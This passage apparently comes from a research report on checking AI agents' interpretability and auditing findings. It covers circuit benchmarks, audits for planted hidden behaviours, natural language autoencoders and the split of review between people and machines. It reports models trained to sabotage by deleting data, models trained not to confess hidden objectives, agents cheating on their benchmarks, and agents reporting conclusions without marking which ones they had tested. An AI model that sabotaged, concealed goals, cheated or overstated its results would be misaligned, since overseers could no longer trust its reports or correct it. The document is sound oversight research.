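But the score depends only on how the agent groups the heads, not on how it describes them. If the agent put all the name movers in one group and called them previous-token heads, the score would be the same as if it had labeled them correctly. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also look alike, because swapping them changes little. A backup head could hide the effect of a swap, just as it hides the effect of a removal. The method covers attention heads but not MLP layers, which do much of the computation in some circuits. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The method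 could help a reviewer choose the best of several runs, but the reviewer would still have to test the descriptions.

### Circuits with known answers

Researchers can avoid both doubtful and memorised answers by building the circuits themselves. Khan and colleagues created AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 circuits with 163 components, from small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs. Because each step of a program corresponds to a particular component, the right answer follows from the program. One of these models takes a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP layer marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks.

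Khan and colleagues also built an agent called HYVE, which studies one component at a time. It observes the component's activity, proposes a role, plans a causal intervention to test that role, and writes and runs the code. If the test refutes the proposed role, the agent tries again, up to three times. It then gives each component a short description and one of five tags, such as "indicator" or "aggregator", and works out what the whole circuit does.

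The table shows the results with four underlying models. People rated the hypotheses and plans from 0 to 2 on a sample of 17 components. The other columns cover the full benchmark.

| Model | Correct tag | Description score (0–1) | Correct task | Hypothesis fits observations | Plan tests hypothesis | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
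| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

The tag accuracy of up to 79% should be compared with a baseline of 64%. In this benchmark, 72 of the 120 MLP layers are "mappers" and 32 of the 43 attention heads are "aggregators", so always giving those two answers would be right 64% of the time without any experiments. The description scores are more informative and much lower.

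The three stronger models almost always proposed a role that fitted what they had observed, but they had more trouble testing it. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half of its attempts to run code failed, often because of ordinary programming mistakes. Claude's code usually worked, but its plans were weaker. A reviewer can easily spot code errors, but a weak plan is harder to catch because it can still produce a convincing result.

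For example, the agent studying the model that counts "x" correctly found that the attention head computes the running fraction, but wrongly claimed that the head attends mainly to the letter "x". The head attends equally to every earlier letter, which is how it gets an average. The agent planned to remove the head and see whether the answers got worse. They would get worse under either explanation, so the test could confirm that the head matters but not how it works.

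Testing explanations helped the agent identify tasks correctly. When Khan and colleagues left out the validation stage, the share it got right fell by 10 percentage points with Claude and 14 with Gemini, but by only 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. Validation also shows reviewers which explanations have evidence behind them, a benefit that this score doesn't measure.

The researchers also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code without HYVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified about 77% of them correctly, the same as HYVE did with the same underlying model. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. A reviewer who saw only the conclusions would not have known which ones it had tested.

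### A circuit in an ordinary model

The benchmark's circuits have about two components on average and follow neat programs. For a harder test, Khan and colleagues used the circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. The paper that first described it came out after the reported training cut-offs of the models, which made memorisation less likely. Three people rated the agent's descriptions of the ten components:

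| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the best description score on the benchmark and the worst result here. This is only one circuit, but it suggests that a good record on artificial circuits does not by itself justify checking an agent's work on natural ones less carefully.

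Khan and colleagues had deliberately included four components that look important but aren't. For example, the output of the last MLP layer points more strongly towards the correct sum than that of any other MLP layer, yet removing it cut accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Gemini often treated evidence such as the direction of an output as proof that a component was responsible for the answer.

Claude did better partly because it revised its explanation after a test failed. It first proposed that the third head carrying the last number was one of the main routes. When removing that head had no effect, Claude suggested it was a backup, removed the two stronger heads as well, and confirmed the idea. A reviewer who sees both attempts has better evidence than one who sees only the final description.

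### The human work behind the scores

Running HYVE on all 84 circuits cost $147.55 with Claude, the most expensive of the four models. That is $1.76 per circuit, about what an expert earns in two minutes at $54 an hour. Measuring how good the explanations were took far more human work, although neither research group reported the hours.

Haklay and colleagues took their reference answers from hand analysis in six earlier studies. Khan and colleagues labelled their 163 components by hand, tracing each one back to a line of the original program. They had no such program for the Llama circuit, so before they could mark the agent's analysis, they had to run their own interventions on 99 addition problems to establish what the ten components did.

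Two graduate students then rated 110 component descriptions, the plans for testing them, and 62 descriptions of whole tasks, without knowing which model had produced each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the same material. The table gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To compare people with machines, the researchers used the lower of the two human scores and the lower of the two machine scores.

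| What they rated | Agreement between the two people | Agreement between people and machines |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the whole task | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Description of a component | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Plan for testing a hypothesis | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Machine judges could therefore do most of the rating of descriptions, but only because everyone had the correct answer in front of them. A new circuit has no known correct answer, so a reviewer has to decide whether the agent's experiments support its claim. That task is closest to the one in the third row, where even the two people often disagreed. On a smaller set of outputs from all four models, the two people's agreement about plans was even lower, at 0.37. The machines agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but this is not very reassuring, because the people often disagreed.

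### An order of checks for one component

A reviewer can save time by starting with the checks that are cheapest and most likely to make the rest unnecessary:

1. Ask the agent's underlying model, in a new session with no data, what it knows about the circuit. If it can name the heads, its agreement with published work counts for little.
2. Confirm that the code changes only the component in question. Huang wrote an automatic test that checks that the chosen head's output is zero before the mixing step and that every other head's output is unchanged.
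3. Remove the component on prompts that the agent didn't use to select it, and compare the effect with removing other heads from the same layer. Measure the probability of the right answer as well as accuracy. On a copying task that GPT-2 small got 99.5% right, removing one of the five most important heads lowered that probability by about a third on average, compared with about 5% for other heads from the same layers.
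4. Try the same removal on an unrelated task. Huang's five heads also affected arithmetic, and a larger run gave no good evidence that they were specific to copying.
5. Remove the component together with any likely backups, such as heads that attend to the same tokens.
6. Find an input on which the claimed role and the most plausible alternative predict different results, and test it.
7. Try different wordings and ordinary text, and record how often the role holds.

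For a small model, most of these checks need little compute. Huang's full set of experiments on GPT-2 small took just over three minutes on an Apple M5 processor. The sixth check takes the most thought, because the reviewer has to come up with an alternative that the agent may not have considered.

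## Confirming reports of hidden behaviour

A report about a model's behaviour is often easier to check than one about what an attention head does. The reviewer can put the model in the situation described and see how it responds, whereas checking an attention head requires changing the model's internal activity. If an agent reports that a model argues against AI regulation whenever a user raises the subject, a few dozen conversations will usually show whether that is true.

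Prompting can't settle a claim about motive in the same way. For example, developers sometimes report that a model bypassed a restriction because it "viewed" the bypass as legitimate. No conversation shows this directly, and the model's own explanation may be wrong. Prompting also can't prove that a model hides nothing, because the reviewer may not have tried the prompt that would reveal a hidden behaviour.

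### Claims about what a model does

The reviewer first turns the report into a prediction that could fail, such as "the model argues against AI regulation in at least half of conversations about it, and the original model does so in fewer than one in ten". It helps to write the yes-or-no question for judging responses before collecting them, so that the reviewer can't change what counts as the behaviour to fit the results.

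A reported behaviour needs to be tested on new prompts, because the agent may have reported only the prompts that produced it. Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, simulates conversations with a model and picks out the most interesting transcripts. Sheshadri and colleagues ran Petri on each of their models with 106 starting instructions and kept the 50 transcripts that scored highest for being concerning or bizarre. Transcripts chosen this way can show that a behaviour occurs, but it is likely to be less common than they suggest.

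The reviewer also needs a baseline for the count. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that they had planted each behaviour by testing every model on 50 scenarios designed to bring it out and comparing the results with those of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model they had started from. Without that comparison, a reviewer could mistake ordinary chatbot flattery for a planted tendency to flatter. When no unaltered copy exists, the reviewer can use an earlier version of the model or an edited prompt.

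Prompts also have to match the conditions in the report. For a blind test of its own audits, Anthropic trained three models to sabotage the company, for instance by deleting data. The models did this when used internally at Anthropic but generally not elsewhere. A reviewer who tried only ordinary chat prompts would probably have rejected a correct report about them.

Agents can build these tests too, but someone has to check that each test measures the right thing. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post, Anthropic reported that 88% of one agent's evaluations measured what they were supposed to. Running one of the other 12% on more prompts would only give a more precise count of the wrong behaviour. Reading some of the prompts and responses is the obvious way to catch faulty tests.

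Asking the model whether it has the behaviour is a poor substitute for any of these steps. Sheshadri and colleagues' models rarely admitted to their behaviour when asked, but many still showed it in normal conversation. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour about animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs.

### Claims about why a model does it

A reviewer can test some claims about causes by changing the supposed cause and counting again how often the behaviour occurs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would this change your answer?* with CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in real conversations and edits the prompts to find what triggers it.

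CHIVE collects 30 responses to each prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 reads them, flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them, and writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour. An agent running on the same model then carries out 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the original question for every response, so the behaviour's rate can be compared across experiments. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

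In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma usually wrote that it returned 2 to 9. CHIVE's explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled the model, and its experiments gave these results:

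| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| Both names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" changed | 17% |
| Only "min" changed | 7% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the names do | 73% |
| Model asked to look for bugs | 43% |

There is strong evidence that the names contributed to the error. Neutral names almost eliminated the error, and names with a similar meaning brought much of it back. Showing the function alone also ruled out the rest of the script as the cause.

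The last row is less clear. The agent tested whether Gemma had noticed the bug and avoided mentioning it to stay helpful, and it marked this idea as refuted because the error still occurred 43% of the time. But asking for bugs had halved the error rate, a drop of 44 percentage points. When Karvonen and colleagues later turned experiments into test questions, they said an edit had an effect if it changed the rate by at least 50 points and no effect if it changed the rate by 15 or less, so this result falls between the two. The request may simply have made Gemma check its arithmetic more carefully, but "refuted" is too strong, and a reviewer who read only the final explanation would not see the problem.

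Small batches make such judgements harder. Karvonen and colleagues used ten responses per batch in a cheaper version of CHIVE, as did *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). If a behaviour occurs half the time, an edit with no effect will appear to change its rate by 50 percentage points or more in about 4% of comparisons between batches of ten, but almost never between batches of 30.

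Experiments like these can also contradict the reasons a model gives. In another case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in 30 out of 30 responses, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. Moving the show to the end of the list cut this to 4 out of 30.

Running the experiment is also more reliable than predicting its result from the transcript. Claude Opus 4.8, shown only the transcript and a proposed edit, was correct in about three-quarters of its predictions of whether the edit would change the behaviour.

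### How well CHIVE's findings hold up

The judge checks that the yes-or-no question captures the behaviour, that each edit matches its description, and that the experiments isolate the claimed cause. For the more careful version of CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues averaged five scores and kept investigations with an average of at least 8 out of 10.

The judge was Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as the agent whose work it scored, so it may have the same blind spots. Karvonen and colleagues don't report comparing the judge's scores with human ones. Most of their manual work went into the screening stage, where they repeatedly read the flagged behaviours and adjusted the instructions until the results were interesting and varied.

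Two later checks give some idea of how many faulty claims the judge accepted. An agent reran each experiment from a description of the edit, and a language model looked for edits that had changed more than one thing. About 90% of claims passed each check. For Gemma, 1,294 of 1,637 claims passed both, so 21% failed at least one. Some of these failures may be due to the rerun, since an agent can carry out an instruction such as "change the athlete to a musician" in many ways. But a result that depends on the exact wording of the edit only weakly supports a general explanation.

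Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of edits and don't treat the explanations as established. They expect many to be partly wrong or to omit important causes. They tried having a language model mark explanations as correct or incorrect, but found this unreliable because an explanation often named something close to the tested cause without matching it. A reviewer can accept that renaming the parameters prevents Gemma's error without accepting the agent's whole explanation.

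An investigation cost about $1.90 in model fees, including $0.75 for verification. This excludes the cost of running the model under study. The researchers think one score would probably be enough instead of five, which would cut the cost of verification to $0.15.

Human verification would cost far more. The judge's input was about 42,000 tokens, or roughly 31,500 words. At an assumed 240 words a minute, a person would need more than two hours to read it, which would cost about $118 at $54 an hour. Reading that much for all 1,736 investigations in one run would take about 3,800 hours.

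A reviewer could instead read the question, the decisive edit, and ten responses, five from before the edit and five from after. If each response reached CHIVE's limit of 500 tokens, this would take about 16 minutes. The sample should include responses the classifier marked "yes" and responses it marked "no", since either label may be wrong. Nobody appears to have timed people doing this. This shorter check would also miss problems in the other experiments, such as the doubtful refutation in Gemma's case.

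### Planted behaviours and natural ones

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they can check reports against what they planted. One of the agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model.

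Scores on such tests mostly measure how often agents find the behaviour, and give little information about false positives. In *AuditBench*, an agent that could only chat with the models succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and the best tool raised this to 58.0%. Even with that tool, all ten of the agent's predictions were wrong in 42% of runs. If each successful run contained exactly one correct prediction, a reviewer would have to test an average of about 17 predictions to find a true one with the best tool, and about 28 with chat alone. The actual numbers may be lower, because several predictions in a run can describe the same behaviour.

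The answer key is also incomplete. Training can change a model in ways nobody intended, and a correct prediction about one of those changes would count as wrong. The benchmark also can't measure how often an agent would raise a false alarm about a model with no hidden behaviour, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent always had to make ten predictions. Sheshadri and colleagues did see agents struggle to distinguish useful evidence from noise.

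A tool that helps agents find planted behaviours may not help with natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's activations, all of which had helped agents find planted behaviours. None of them improved predictions about the natural behaviours that CHIVE had found. The researchers suggest that narrow training leaves unusual content in the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so the activations may contain nothing unusual.

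### Reports that nothing is hidden

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little", as Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him. How little depends on how often the audit would have found a problem. If p is the probability of a hidden behaviour before the audit and s is the chance that the audit would find it, then after an audit that finds nothing, the probability is

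p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

assuming the audit never raises false alarms. Suppose p is 10%. An audit with the 58% success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench* would lower it to 4.5%, and one with the 35.5% rate of the agent that could only chat would lower it to 6.7%.

Repeating the same audit may not help much, because it can miss the same behaviours every time. The agent that could only chat recognised a model's habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64 runs, and in 41 when it was given summaries of Petri's conversations. But it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 without them. A reviewer who receives a report of no hidden behaviour should therefore ask which methods the agent used. Trying a different method is probably more useful than repeating the same one.

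The value of s is also hard to know for a real model. The best tool in *AuditBench* found more than 80% of behaviours in models trained on documents describing them. It gave much smaller gains for models trained on example conversations, and the gains largely disappeared when the researchers used their stronger method of training models not to confess. Nobody can say in advance which of these models a naturally occurring behaviour would resemble.

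### Turning internal activity into text

When prompting can't settle why a model acted as it did, researchers often look at its activations. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey describes translating internal activity into text as tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that do this, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

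One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) presented in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation vector h into a short text, and the other uses only that text to produce a rebuilt vector ĥ. Nobody can check the text directly against what the activation encodes, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* acknowledges, so training rewards accurate rebuilding instead. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained,

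FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation vector. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

A high score doesn't mean that the text is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes how researchers started training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with deliberately false descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained normally, even though only 0.7% of its statements fitted the text that the model was reading. For the normal NLA, the figure was still only 7.6%. Anthropic's NLA for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 did better, with 64% of its claims about themes judged plausible, 28% of those about particular people or things, and 24% of those about details.

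These percentages cover only claims that someone can check against the input. They don't directly measure how often an NLA's claims about a belief or a plan are correct, which is usually what a reviewer wants to know.

A plausible reading can also point to the wrong cause. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The NLA's text described famous streamers, and xqc is one, so an agent concluded that Gemma had chosen the name because it was famous. But "xqc" was the default setting of another tool listed in the prompt, and changing that default stopped the behaviour.

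Across the Gemma experiments, NLA readings made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would do nothing. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that changed the behaviour. The readings almost never included a claim that one thing had caused another.

### What it takes to corroborate a reading

The quickest checks use only the reading and the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. A reviewer can discard a detail that appears at only one token and compare the rest with the conversation.

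Whether the reading adds anything to the transcript is also worth checking. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that NLAs had helped to explain and described them, without the causes, to two Claude models trained before the NLA paper came out. For every behaviour, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. A reviewer can run the same test before looking at the reading. If the cause was easy to guess, the reading may still support it, but the transcript alone would have led to the same hypothesis.

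Stronger evidence comes from outside the NLA. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. For one prompt that mentioned vodka, the NLA's readings suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian answer, so that word alone was not responsible. Following the readings, the researchers found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. This faulty data is good evidence for the explanation, even if many details in the readings were wrong.

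Researchers can also edit the text, convert it back into an activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. One reading by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggested that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". When they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, Claude rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, but the steering worked only about half the time. A failure is hard to interpret because the reading could be wrong or the steering could have failed.

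None of these studies reports how many hours people spent on corroboration. Testing an edited prompt requires only access to the model and a batch of new responses. Steering requires access to the model's activations, and usually only the developer can search the training data. Someone outside the company may be able to test only edited prompts.

Claims that a model recognised a test without mentioning it are the hardest to corroborate. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected, their readings showed signs of test awareness more often in evaluation transcripts than in real use, and less often after they made the evaluations more realistic. This supports the measurement in general, but it doesn't show that recognising a test caused a model to behave well in a particular case.

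To confirm a report of hidden behaviour, a reviewer would have to give the model the same opportunity in a setting it took to be real. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about CHIVE, points out that this can be difficult when the scenario has to offer the model a chance to kill someone. It recommends treating causal claims based on such readings as only suggestive. If nobody can run the experiment, the reviewer should record the claim as unconfirmed, however many readings agree with it.

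## Dividing the checks between people and machines

A full review of an agent's study takes a person about 2.3 hours, so 100 studies would take 230 hours, or nearly six working weeks. A machine reviewer takes far less human time, but it misses some errors and flags some sound work as wrong. A team can have machines check everything and people check a selection, though how well this works depends on which findings people check.

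### Choosing what a person should see

Suppose that a finding is wrong with probability p, that an unnoticed error would waste L hours of later work, and that a check takes v hours. If the check catches every error, each hour of checking saves an average of

pL / v

hours. A team can start with the findings for which this is highest and stop when it falls below 1.

A finding that is probably right can still be worth checking first. If it has a 10% chance of being wrong and an error would waste 100 hours, a 2.3-hour check saves an average of 4.3 hours for each hour spent. The same check saves less than one hour per hour spent on a finding that has a 50% chance of being wrong if an error would waste only four hours.

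L depends on what people build on the finding, so a team can estimate L by counting the experiments that use the finding. Some harms can't be measured in hours. For example, if a company would release a model partly because an agent reported no hidden behaviour, a person should check that report even if it looks plausible.

Surprising findings are more likely to be wrong, even after a machine has passed them. If a machine reviewer flags 80% of wrong findings and 10% of sound ones, a claim with a 70% chance of being right before the review has a 91% chance after passing it. A surprising claim that started at 20% reaches only 53%. This fits the experience of Goodfire's staff, whose agents tended to mistake bugs for breakthroughs. Expected results can also be wrong, as with the Mary-and-John circuit that scored −4.2%, so surprise shouldn't be the only criterion for choosing which findings people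 check.

Disagreement between machine reviews is another reason for a person to check a finding, as Bai and colleagues suggested. It reveals where the reviewer is inconsistent, but not errors the reviewer misses every time.

### Which questions to give to each

Machines are well suited to questions that running or comparing files can settle, such as whether the code works, reproduces the reported numbers, and does what the report describes. MechEvalAgent found more problems of this kind than people did.

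Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, built such checks into the research process. Their agents devised ways to train misbehaviour out of small models. Before an agent could train anything, it had to write a short paper describing its method and pass checks by two machine monitors. One monitor read the code for forbidden data, and the other compared the code with the paper. Any later edit to the code cancelled the approval. The system also froze the paper before the results came in, so the agent couldn't change its reasons to suit them.

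People are more useful for deciding whether a test is relevant to the claim. Code can run perfectly and still provide very little evidence about the claim, as it would have in the planned test of the fraction-computing head in Khan and colleagues' study. Since people often disagreed about such plans, an important finding may need two reviewers.

It is probably better to give a human reviewer the claim, the experiment that is supposed to decide it, its code, and any objections from the machine than to have them start from the raw logs. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three sets of runs at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation. Each set produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often formed biased or incorrect impressions.

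### An example with 100 findings

Suppose 30 of 100 findings are wrong, and the machine reviewer again flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones. These rates are assumed, but the 2.3 hours per human check was measured.

| | Findings | Wrong | Hours for a person to check them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the machine | 31 | 24 | 71 |
| Passed by the machine | 69 | 6 | 159 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 230 |

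Checking only the flagged findings takes 71 hours and removes 24 of the 30 errors. The team then accepts 76 findings, six of which (about 8%) are wrong. Finding an error takes three hours on average among the flagged findings but 26 among the passed ones. Checking the passed findings too is therefore worthwhile only if an unnoticed error would lose the team more than about 26 hours.

A random check of the passed findings is still useful, because checking only the flagged ones can't show how many errors the machine reviewer missed. Nobody would know in advance that it catches 80% of errors. Checking ten of the 69 passed findings adds 23 hours, for a total of 94, and has a 62% chance of finding at least one of the six errors among them. Checking 20 instead adds 46 hours and raises that chance to 88%.

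The same 23 hours would allow 20 minutes for each of the 69. That is too short for a full review, but it may be long enough to judge whether the main test is relevant to the claim. Nobody appears to have timed a check of this kind.

The example also assumes that people judge every flagged finding correctly. If they wrongly dismissed a quarter of the machine's 24 correct objections, six more errors would get through, in addition to the six the machine missed. It should help if the machine gives a specific reason for each objection.

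### When the reviewer shares the agent's mistakes

The arithmetic is much less favourable if the agent and the reviewer tend to make the same mistakes. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Part of their concern is that errors are correlated, because research agents share weights, training processes and data, and human researchers share systematic biases. Correlated errors can make a body of evidence look much stronger than it is.

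MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues that shows how a blind spot can pass from a model to a tool built from it. The tools were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about a model's activations. The researchers built one from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss its own fixation but caught the other one. The pattern recurred with 20 models that each had a secret word.

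Suppose the machine reviewer cannot detect half of the 30 errors in the example but still catches 80% of the others.

| | No shared blind spot | Half of the errors invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged | 31 | 19 |
| Hours to check the flagged findings | 71 | 44 |
| Errors among the passed findings | 6 of 69 | 18 of 81 |
| Chance that ten random checks of passed findings reveal at least two errors | 21% | 71% |

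With the blind spot, the team spends 27 fewer hours on flagged findings and lets through three times as many errors. Anyone looking only at the review hours and the number of flags would think the agent had improved. Random checks are the best protection in this example. Two errors in ten such checks would be a good reason to check more, though they wouldn't prove that the machine has a blind spot.

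Running the machine reviewer again doesn't reliably catch the errors it missed the first time. A wrong finding would pass three reviews only 0.8% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but the second and third reviews add nothing if all three miss the same errors. Even a reviewer based on a different model may share some of the agent's mistakes, as the agents in Fei and colleagues' study did.

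Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to run their agents, to monitor and approve the code, and to confirm suspected cheating afterwards. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. That figure is best read as a minimum, because it would leave out any trick that Claude doesn't recognise as cheating.

### Whether models can judge research

A team might also want a model to decide which findings matter most. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related skill, judging research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 AI safety research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one, and the model has to pick the same one.

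The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so 60% is only narrowly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

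The human figure depends on how Baig and colleagues collected and selected the judgements. Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time. Agreement reached 68% for judgements that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion, and it rose further when they kept only pairs with scores at least two points apart. In the comments on the forum post about *TASTE*, the author accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models, which had no such discussion, do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other.

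Some of the models' errors look avoidable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs written for different questions, which implies it got only about four of the 18 pairs written for the same question right. Removing the question improved models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. A team that uses a model to rank findings should show it each pair in both orders, and could try leaving out the original question.

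Judging a proposal differs from checking a result. Anyone can count how many examples an agent's code used, but a proposal has no data or code to examine, so the judge has to predict whether the work will succeed and whether it will matter. The correct answer in *TASTE* is also only an expert's preference. In Baig and colleagues' analysis of the discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise, and another 21% came from different views of what makes a proposal valuable.

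A low score on *TASTE* is therefore compatible with MechEvalAgent's success at finding faulty code. It is a better reason to keep people deciding which findings matter than to keep them checking code. Judging whether an experiment is well designed falls somewhere between those two tasks. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with peer reviewers' soundness scores. A team could test a machine reviewer on proposals like these before trusting it to assess experimental plans.

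### Replacing review with a measured task

Some explanations may not need review. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for judging interpretability by its performance on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the problem researchers want to solve. Suppose an agent reports that a feature makes a model flatter its users. A reviewer could spend hours checking the explanation, or switch the feature off and measure how much the flattery falls and whether the model gets worse at other things. If the flattery falls without side effects, the intervention is useful even if the feature's label is slightly wrong.

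Models do much better at research when there is a score to improve. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval for its advantage was 1.15 to 4.37 times. In Anthropic's earlier *Automated Alignment Researchers* study, agents reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct labels, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

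The study by Chen and colleagues is a larger test of the same approach, although its agents trained models instead of explaining them. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, the agents tried to improve a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved,

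(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieves 90% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, its ordinary average is 60%, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmarks. The system also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

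The best methods' share of the possible improvement ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. These methods also beat the untrained models on a hidden benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. In simulated conversations run with Petri, they did better in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to develop one. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers worked on. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

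Scoring methods on benchmarks shifts human effort from checking individual findings to checking the benchmarks. Reviewing all 1,601 methods at 2.3 hours each would take about 3,700 hours. With benchmark scores, people need to choose and validate the benchmarks only once for each problem, and can then closely review the highest-scoring methods. This saves the most time when many methods share one benchmark, and may save none when each finding needs its own.

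#### High scores with false explanations

The main objection is that a method can score well while the explanation of why it works is false. In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents' methods became more complex over time and their scores rose. The scores were real, but the added complexity probably didn't explain them, because the connection between complexity and score weakened or reversed among methods from the same stage of a run.

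Supporters of proxy tasks can reply that a false explanation does little harm if people rely only on the measured effect. People who want to use the explanation for something else can test it for that use too. In the flattery example, a reviewer could use the label to predict what the feature will do in a new setting, then measure what it does. If the prediction is wrong, the label is no longer much use, even if it originally scored well.

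This reply is convincing only if the tests resemble how people will use the finding. When Chen and colleagues' agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Even several benchmarks can miss important differences. Two runs that accepted only unusual methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as the ordinary runs, but in the simulated conversations the unusual method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery.

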